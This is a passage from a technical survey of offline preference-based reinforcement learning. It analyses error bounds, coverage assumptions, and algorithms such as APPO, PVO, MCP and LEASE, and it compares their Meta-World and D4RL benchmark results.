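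The bound depends quadratically on the error in $r_1$, as in the fast rates for regularised objectives. It depends linearly on the error in $r_2$, because that error moves the boundary of the allowed policies, so the whole bound shrinks only as 1/√N. M can be large when the constraint is hard to satisfy. If the best available policy exceeds the minimum by only 0.05, and switching to it lowers the regularised objective by 1, then M is about 20 and an error of 0.01 in $r_2$ adds 0.2 to the bound.

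A cautious version raises the required minimum by $e_2$ and finds λ by bisection. With high probability, its policy fully satisfies the true constraint, and the bound has $2Me_2$ in place of $Me_2$. If it can't certify that any policy meets the stricter requirement, it stops without returning one.

All these bounds require the data to cover every feature direction, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ contain κ. The bounds also assume that the learner can compute exact averages over all prompts and answers. With several constraints, the error bounds still hold for each constraint separately, but the convergence rates in T don't carry over.

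Latham and Moharrami tried a variant with a heuristic step size on about 74,000 comparisons labelled for safety and helpfulness. The variant maximised safety while requiring 70% of the possible gain in helpfulness. Helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just short of the required −0.647, and safety rose from −1.90 to −1.60. These scores come from the fitted rewards, so the experiment tests the optimisation but not the effect of reward errors.

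### Feasible rewards without a choice model

In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues drop the link function for sequential problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. Their method keeps every reward function under which, in each recorded pair, the rejected trajectory's total reward exceeds the preferred one's by at most a tolerance t. Each label gives one linear inequality, so linear programming can search the resulting set.

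This makes the method robust to judges who violate the Bradley–Terry model by never making mistakes. Kim and colleagues give an example with three actions, where such a judge prefers the third to the second and the second to the first. The class contains only reward vectors of length at most 1. If comparisons of the first two actions are more than about 40 times as common as comparisons of the last two, the MLE uses nearly all of this length to separate the first two actions and ranks the second above the third. The pessimistic MLE also picks the second action. The linear programme finds the right action because its inequalities give rare and common comparisons equal weight.

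The same property is a weakness when judges make mistakes. If a beats b in 99 of 100 comparisons, the set requires their rewards to differ by at most t, just as it would after 50 wins each. Once every recorded pair has at least one label each way, the set contains the negative of every reward function in it, so the labels no longer show which behaviour is better.

The guarantee for preference data covers new comparisons, not the value of a policy. The claim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any reward in the set violates the tolerance on a new comparison with probability at most $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2N)}$, which is 3.4% for N = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. But the proof treats the reward as fixed before the data arrive, while the learner chooses it afterwards. For example, if there are a million separate pairs of answers and the dataset covers 1,000 of them, a reward can fit those 1,000 and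 get all the others wrong, violating a tolerance of zero on 99.9% of new comparisons. A correct bound for every reward in the set would need N to be large compared with the number of state-action pairs.

No method of this kind can guarantee a good policy in general, because both reward functions in Wang and colleagues' three-outcome example satisfy the inequalities.

Kim and colleagues narrow the set of rewards by adding recordings of an expert and keeping only rewards under which the expert is nearly optimal, again using linear inequalities. Unlike DCPPO, which also learns from recorded behaviour, their method doesn't assume a formula for the expert's choices. In simulations with 10 states and 2 actions, the linear programme's error fell faster than the pessimistic MLE's as the number of comparisons grew, but the simulated judge never made a mistake.

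## Algorithms that can be run, and the datasets they are tested on, 2021 to 2026

FREEHAND and most other general offline methods depend on a search over policies and confidence sets that nobody knows how to carry out with neural networks. Researchers usually fit a reward model instead and pass its output to a standard offline algorithm, with no guarantee for preference data. Several methods from 2024 onwards each have a theorem and an approximate version that runs on simulated robots.

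### What the datasets contain

An offline preference dataset contains a large set of recorded behaviour without rewards and a much smaller set of labelled comparisons between pieces of that behaviour. A widely used benchmark from Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) records the behaviour of agents still learning Meta-World tasks, in which a simulated robot arm does things such as open drawers and press buttons. Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, report that its datasets range from 300,000 to 2.4 million steps, depending on the task.

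Experimenters then draw 500 or 1,000 pairs of segments at random, with each segment covering 25 steps of a 500-step episode. A script labels the pairs using the true reward. In Kang and Oh's (2025) version, the segment with the higher total reward is labeled as preferred if the totals differ by more than 12.5, and otherwise the pair is labeled a tie. A thousand pairs contain at most 50,000 steps, which is 17% of the smallest recording and 2% of the largest.

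Human labels are rarer than scripted ones. The Uni-RLHF collection has 2,000 comparisons per dataset, labelled by crowd workers in one version and by a script in another. The 2023 paper that introduced Preference Transformer, a reward model that reads a whole segment at once, used smaller sets of about 100 to 1,000 human-labelled comparisons. Wang and Zhou (2026) describe the Meta-World labels in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* as real human feedback, but according to their appendix, a script produced them from the true reward.

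A method can score well without learning from the labels. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023, first a 2021 preprint), Shin, Dragan and Brown tried trivial reward functions on standard offline tasks. Many of the policies were still good, so those tasks can't be used to check whether a learned reward is right. They picked out tasks where the reward does matter and added new ones with more open-ended goals. Trivial rewards probably work because a pessimistic learner avoids behaviour that isn't in the data, so if the data mostly contain competent behaviour, it will imitate that behaviour whatever the reward. In the OPRIDE experiments, zero rewards also did almost as well as the best method on the pushing task. Kang and Oh chose the Meta-World recordings partly because random or constant rewards fail on them.

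### How well the data fit the theorems

| Assumption | Meta-World recordings with scripted labels | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | Holds for the random draws, but each agent's behaviour depended on its earlier experience | Check how the builder made the data |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories | Fails: each segment is 5% of an episode | Read off the data |
| One behaviour policy | Fails: the recordings mix agents at many stages of learning | Needs a log of the policies |
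| Coverage of the comparator | Unknown | Possible only if the mixture of policies is known |
| Bradley–Terry labels | Fails: the script never errs | Ask several people about the same pair |

Short segments have some advantages over whole episodes. Their total rewards vary less, which reduces κ. Comparing segments that start and end in different states can also detect potential shaping, which comparing whole trajectories can't. However, a person may prefer a segment because it ends with the arm about to reach the button, while the theorems assume that preferences depend only on rewards within the segment.

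None of the methods below requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities. However, the mixture of policies matters for coverage, because the bounds based on per-step coverage require data from a single Markov policy.

Kang and Oh (2026) also built "medium-expert" datasets, whose coverage can be bounded. Of every 600 trajectories, 50 come from an expert at the task, 50 from experts at variants of it, 100 from experts at other tasks, 200 from a random policy and 200 from an expert that acts greedily only half the time. Random noise is added to every policy's actions. The task expert's noisy trajectories make up a twelfth of the data, so $C_{tr}$ is at most 12 if the comparator is that expert with the noise included. If the comparator is the same expert without noise, $C_{tr}$ is infinite, because exact copies of its actions have probability zero in the data.

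Error-free labels also conflict with the theorems' dependence on κ. The reward models in these experiments output values between −1 and 1 per step, so the totals of two segments can differ by up to 50, and κ is about $5\times10^{21}$. No bound that contains κ² is informative for a run with 1,000 labels. Wang and Zhou did test noisy labels, by flipping a random fraction of them on the drawer task. Their method's success rate fell more slowly than that of a standard offline algorithm with a fitted reward.

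### A game between the policy and the reward

Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization (APPO), the 2025 algorithm of Kang and Oh, replaces FREEHAND's confidence set with a penalty. It starts from the maximum likelihood reward $\hat r$. For the current policy π, an adversary then picks the reward that minimises

$$J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\tau,\tau'\sim\mu}\Big|[r(\tau)-r(\tau')]-[\hat r(\tau)-\hat r(\tau')]\Big|,$$

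where $J_r$ is the value under reward r and μ is the behaviour policy. The adversary can cheaply lower the value of behaviour that the data don't cover. But if it undervalues the comparator by x relative to $\hat r$, the penalty is at least $\lambda x/C_{tr}$. When λ exceeds $C_{tr}$, this costs the adversary more than it gains.

An offline learner can't run π to compute $J_r(\pi)$, so APPO uses the identity

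$$J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[Q_h(s_h,\pi)-Q_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $Q_h$ is the action value of π under r and $Q_h(s,\pi)$ is its average over π's actions. The right-hand side needs only recorded states and actions, and it has the same form as the first term in OPAC's objective. The adversary therefore chooses a value function f directly. The reward implied by f at each step is $f_h(s_h,a_h)$ minus the expected value of f at the next step, which the learner computes with a fitted transition model. The policy then raises the probability of each action in proportion to $e^{\eta f}$, and the two steps repeat.

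Let R bound the total reward, A be the number of actions, and $\mathcal R$ and $\mathcal F$ be the per-step reward and value-function classes. If the classes contain the true reward, the true transitions and every relevant value function, APPO reaches a gap of ε with on the order of

$$\frac{\kappa^2C_{tr}^2H\log|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ labelled pairs}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{R^4H^5\log A\,\log|\mathcal F|}{\varepsilon^4}\ \text{ unlabelled pairs.}$$

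The second number grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ because the algorithm needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, and each new policy depends on all the value functions computed so far. For R = 1, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the number is about a billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Kang and Oh cite the 2023 lower bound to say that trajectory coverage is essential in offline PbRL. But the sharper change-of-measure lemma applies to their setting, because their rewards are sums over steps and their data come from a single Markov policy. The lemma doesn't improve APPO's bound, which uses absolute errors, but their 2026 paper analyses a variant with squared errors, for which the lemma limits the square of the coverage coefficient to $H\,C_{sa}/2$, as it does for FREEHAND.

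Unlike the analysed algorithm, the code uses discounted rewards, a gradient-trained policy with an entropy bonus, and a λ chosen by hand because $C_{tr}$ is unknown. It also replaces the expected value of the next state with the value of the recorded next state. This is harmless in a deterministic simulator, but it can bias the penalty when transitions are random.

### Fitting a value function to the preferences

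Preference-based Value Optimization (PVO), from the 2026 paper, does without the game. It fits a reward $\hat r$ and a transition model by maximum likelihood, then finds the value function f that minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^N\Big([r_f(\tau_n)-r_f(\tau_n')]-[\hat r(\tau_n)-\hat r(\tau_n')]\Big)^2,$$

where the implied per-step reward is now $r_f(s_h,a_h)=f_h(s_h,a_h)-\mathbb E[\max_a f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a)]$. The learned policy takes the action with the highest f. The loss compares totals because preference labels control the error of $\hat r$ only over whole trajectories, not at each step.

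The greedy policy for f is optimal for the reward $r_f$, so its suboptimality under the true reward is at most the error of $r_f$ under the optimal policy plus its error under the greedy policy. The loss bounds these errors on the data, and a coverage coefficient $C_\mu$ transfers the bounds to the two policies. PVO needs on the order of $\kappa^2C_\mu^2\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon^2$ labelled pairs and $C_\mu^2V_{\max}^2H^2\log(|\mathcal P||\mathcal F|)/\varepsilon^2$ unlabelled ones, where $V_{\max}$ bounds the value functions and $\mathcal P$ is the transition class. Both numbers grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, which improves on APPO's $1/\varepsilon^4$.

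The guarantee requires all-policy coverage. Because the learned policy isn't known in advance, $C_\mu$ is the worst case over every greedy policy in the class. The analysed algorithm has no pessimism, so it can fail like the greedy learner in the three-arm example, which picked an arm that had won its only comparison.

The code is more conservative than the theory because it builds on Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm. IQL estimates a moderately high value among the actions in the data instead of the maximum over all actions. Its policy imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones, which keeps it close to the data. The theorem doesn't cover this restriction. The code also omits the transition model. Adding one changed average success by at most about two percentage points in either direction, but Meta-World can't show how well omitting the model would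 work with random transitions.

### Planning against the worst model

Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), Wang and Zhou's algorithm, lets the adversary choose both the reward and the transition model, with a separate penalty for moving each away from its maximum likelihood fit. MCP looks for the policy with the highest value, relative to a reference distribution, under the worst such choice. The policy starts out uniformly random and improves in small steps, as in APPO.

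After enough iterations, the gap is at most of order

$$\kappa R\,C_R\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N_R/\delta)}{N}}+R\,H\,(C_P+M_P)\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N_P/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\mathcal N_R$ and $\mathcal N_P$ measure the size of the reward and transition classes. The coefficients $C_R$ and $C_P$ concern only the comparator and are at most $C_{tr}$ and $C_{sa}$.

$M_P$ measures how well the data cover every policy that the algorithm passes through, although Wang and Zhou present this as a guarantee under coverage of the comparator alone. The first of those policies is uniformly random, so $M_P$ can be huge from the first iteration if an expert recorded the data. $M_P$ also appears in their bound on how much worse the learned policy can be than the behaviour policy.

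Additional structure can weaken the coverage requirement for transitions. Suppose the state has ten independent components, and each takes a given value twice as often under the comparator as in the data. The ratio for the full state is then $2^{10}=1{,}024$. If each component's next value depends only on itself and the action, the transition coefficient can use the ratio for a single component, which is 2, but this structure doesn't reduce the reward coefficient $C_R$.

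In the code, the learner simulates only about two steps at a time instead of planning over whole trajectories, and returns its last policy instead of a mixture of all of them. The code also adds a term that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions. On the lever-pulling task, the learner made little progress when either penalty was removed.

### Generating more comparisons

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) aims to use few preference labels. It trains three reward models on 100 comparisons, simulates new pairs of trajectories in a learned transition model, and labels them with the reward models. It keeps a simulated pair only if the reward models are confident on average and nearly agree. It then retrains the reward models on the real and simulated labels and passes the reward to a standard offline algorithm.

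Their first theorem bounds the reward model's expected log-loss by the sum of its training loss, terms for sample size and model complexity, and ηΩ, where η is the fraction of simulated labels that are wrong and Ω is the largest possible loss on one pair. Simulating more labels doesn't reduce ηΩ. On three robot-hand datasets, the selection rule raised the accuracy of simulated labels from 85.4% to 87.4%, so η was still about 0.13. If the model can make a wrong prediction with 95% confidence, Ω is at least 3.0 and ηΩ is at least 0.38, which is more than half the log-loss of a model that always predicts 50%.

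The second theorem compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with the behaviour policy, a weaker target than the best covered policy. With discount factor γ, the shortfall is at most

$$\xi+\frac{1+C(\hat\pi)}{1-\gamma}\cdot O\Big(\frac1{\sqrt N}\Big),\qquad C(\hat\pi)=\left|\frac{\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r^*-\hat r]}{\mathbb E_{\mu}[r^*-\hat r]}\right|,$$

where ξ is the loss from the offline algorithm itself. The denominator is a plain average, so positive and negative errors can cancel and make the coefficient infinite. Adding a constant to $\hat r$ also changes $C(\hat\pi)$, although it changes no preference probability. The coefficient therefore says little about how well the data cover the policy.

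Liu and colleagues tested LEASE on D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks in which a score of 100 matches an expert policy. They used crowd-sourced labels for simulated walking and running, and scripted labels for a robot hand. They ran LEASE with two offline algorithms, IQL and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data.

| Tasks and offline algorithm | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE | 2,000 labels |
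|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, CQL | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| Walking and running, IQL | 65.2 | 66.4 | 77.9 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 59.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 67.1 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

LEASE comes close to the results with 2,000 labels in three of the four rows. For walking and running with CQL, it scored 63.6 with only 20 labels. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the rewards in D4RL. Shin and colleagues' finding suggests another explanation, that these scores depend little on the reward. The experiments include no constant-reward baseline that could rule this out.

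### Labels of plus and minus one

A simpler way to apply ordinary offline methods to preference data is to give every step of a preferred segment a reward of +1 and every step of a rejected one −1. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Binary Reward Labeling* that if no state-action pair occurs twice in the dataset, these labels fit the preferences best among all rewards between −1 and 1, for any increasing link function. This is because a larger difference between the two segments' total rewards always improves the fit, and with no repeated pairs, every difference can be as large as possible at the same time. They report that standard offline algorithms trained on these labels often do about as well as with the true rewards, and beat recent preference-based methods in most cases.

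The lemma concerns fit, not the value of the learned policy. When a state-action pair recurs, its average label is twice its win rate minus one, so the learner in effect favours behaviour that wins often. In the earlier example, one policy earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and another always earns 0.5. If the data contain both policies equally often, the first wins 47% of its comparisons and the second wins 53%. A learner trained on these labels therefore picks the second, although the first has twice the expected reward.

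### Results on Meta-World

The table averages success rates over eight tasks, each tested with 500 and with 1,000 labels, using the recordings of Choi and colleagues. All the methods except the first learn from preferences. Inverse Preference Learning fits a value function directly to the labels, and Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization fits a policy directly to them. Neither has a bound of the kind discussed here.

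| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| IQL with the true reward | 86.1% |
| PVO | 67.6% |
| IQL with a fitted reward, as run for the PVO paper | 56.3% |
| APPO | 55.0% |
| MCP | 51.2% |
| IQL with a fitted reward, as run for the APPO paper | 50.0% |
| Preference Transformer | 39.8% |
| Inverse Preference Learning | 26.9% |
| Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization | 15.5% |

Random seeds alone give averages like these a standard error of roughly one percentage point, which is too small to explain PVO's lead on this benchmark. APPO beats IQL in the APPO paper, but not when compared with the later IQL run, for which Kang and Oh tuned one of IQL's settings. Wang and Zhou rank MCP first because it has the best average rank among the methods they compare, which don't include PVO. Its average success rate is lower than APPO's, mainly because it does much worse on the dial-turning task (39%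 against 81% with 500 labels).

Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With 500 labels, APPO succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, compared with 0.3% for IQL in the same paper. At sweeping, APPO succeeded only 27% of the time, compared with 87% for IQL. APPO also outperformed IQL trained with the true reward on two tasks, so the first row of the table isn't an upper limit, and part of each score reflects the offline algorithm rather than the use of preferences.

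PVO's advantage is less consistent on the medium-expert data. It averaged 70.5%, against 62.8% for IQL and 24.2% for APPO, but IQL did better in 9 of the 16 settings and tied in one. Most of PVO's lead came from the dial-turning task. APPO did far worse than both, even though its guarantee has the weaker coverage assumption and the noisy expert's coverage coefficient is at most 12 here.

### Does any experiment test a rate?

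All three Meta-World papers vary the number of labels from 100 to 2,000 and plot final success rates, but none compares its curves with a predicted rate. Kang and Oh used the dial-turning task for PVO's curve, which is a poor choice for measuring a rate because PVO already does well on that task with about 100 labels.

If the label term in the bounds accounted for the whole shortfall from 100% success, doubling the labels would reduce the shortfall by 29%. In the published averages, going from 500 to 1,000 labels reduced it by 5% for APPO, 9% for PVO and 10% for MCP. This rough comparison suggests that something other than the number of labels limits these methods. It doesn't contradict the theorems, which give upper limits on lost reward and include terms that more labels can't reduce.

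The main theoretical difference between APPO and PVO is in their bounds on the number of unlabelled trajectories needed, which scale as $1/\varepsilon^4$ for APPO and $1/\varepsilon^2$ for PVO. Neither paper varies this number while holding the rest fixed. The PVO paper comes closest to testing coverage, with an experiment that mixes expert and random trajectories on the dial task. With 75% random trajectories, $C_{tr}$ is at most 4 for the policy that generated the expert part. Success fell for every method as the random share grew, but Kang and Oh didn't compare the decline with the bounds. Rates have been checked directly only on much smaller problems, such as the four-action simulation of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, where the pessimistic policy's gap shrank as $1/\sqrt{N}$.
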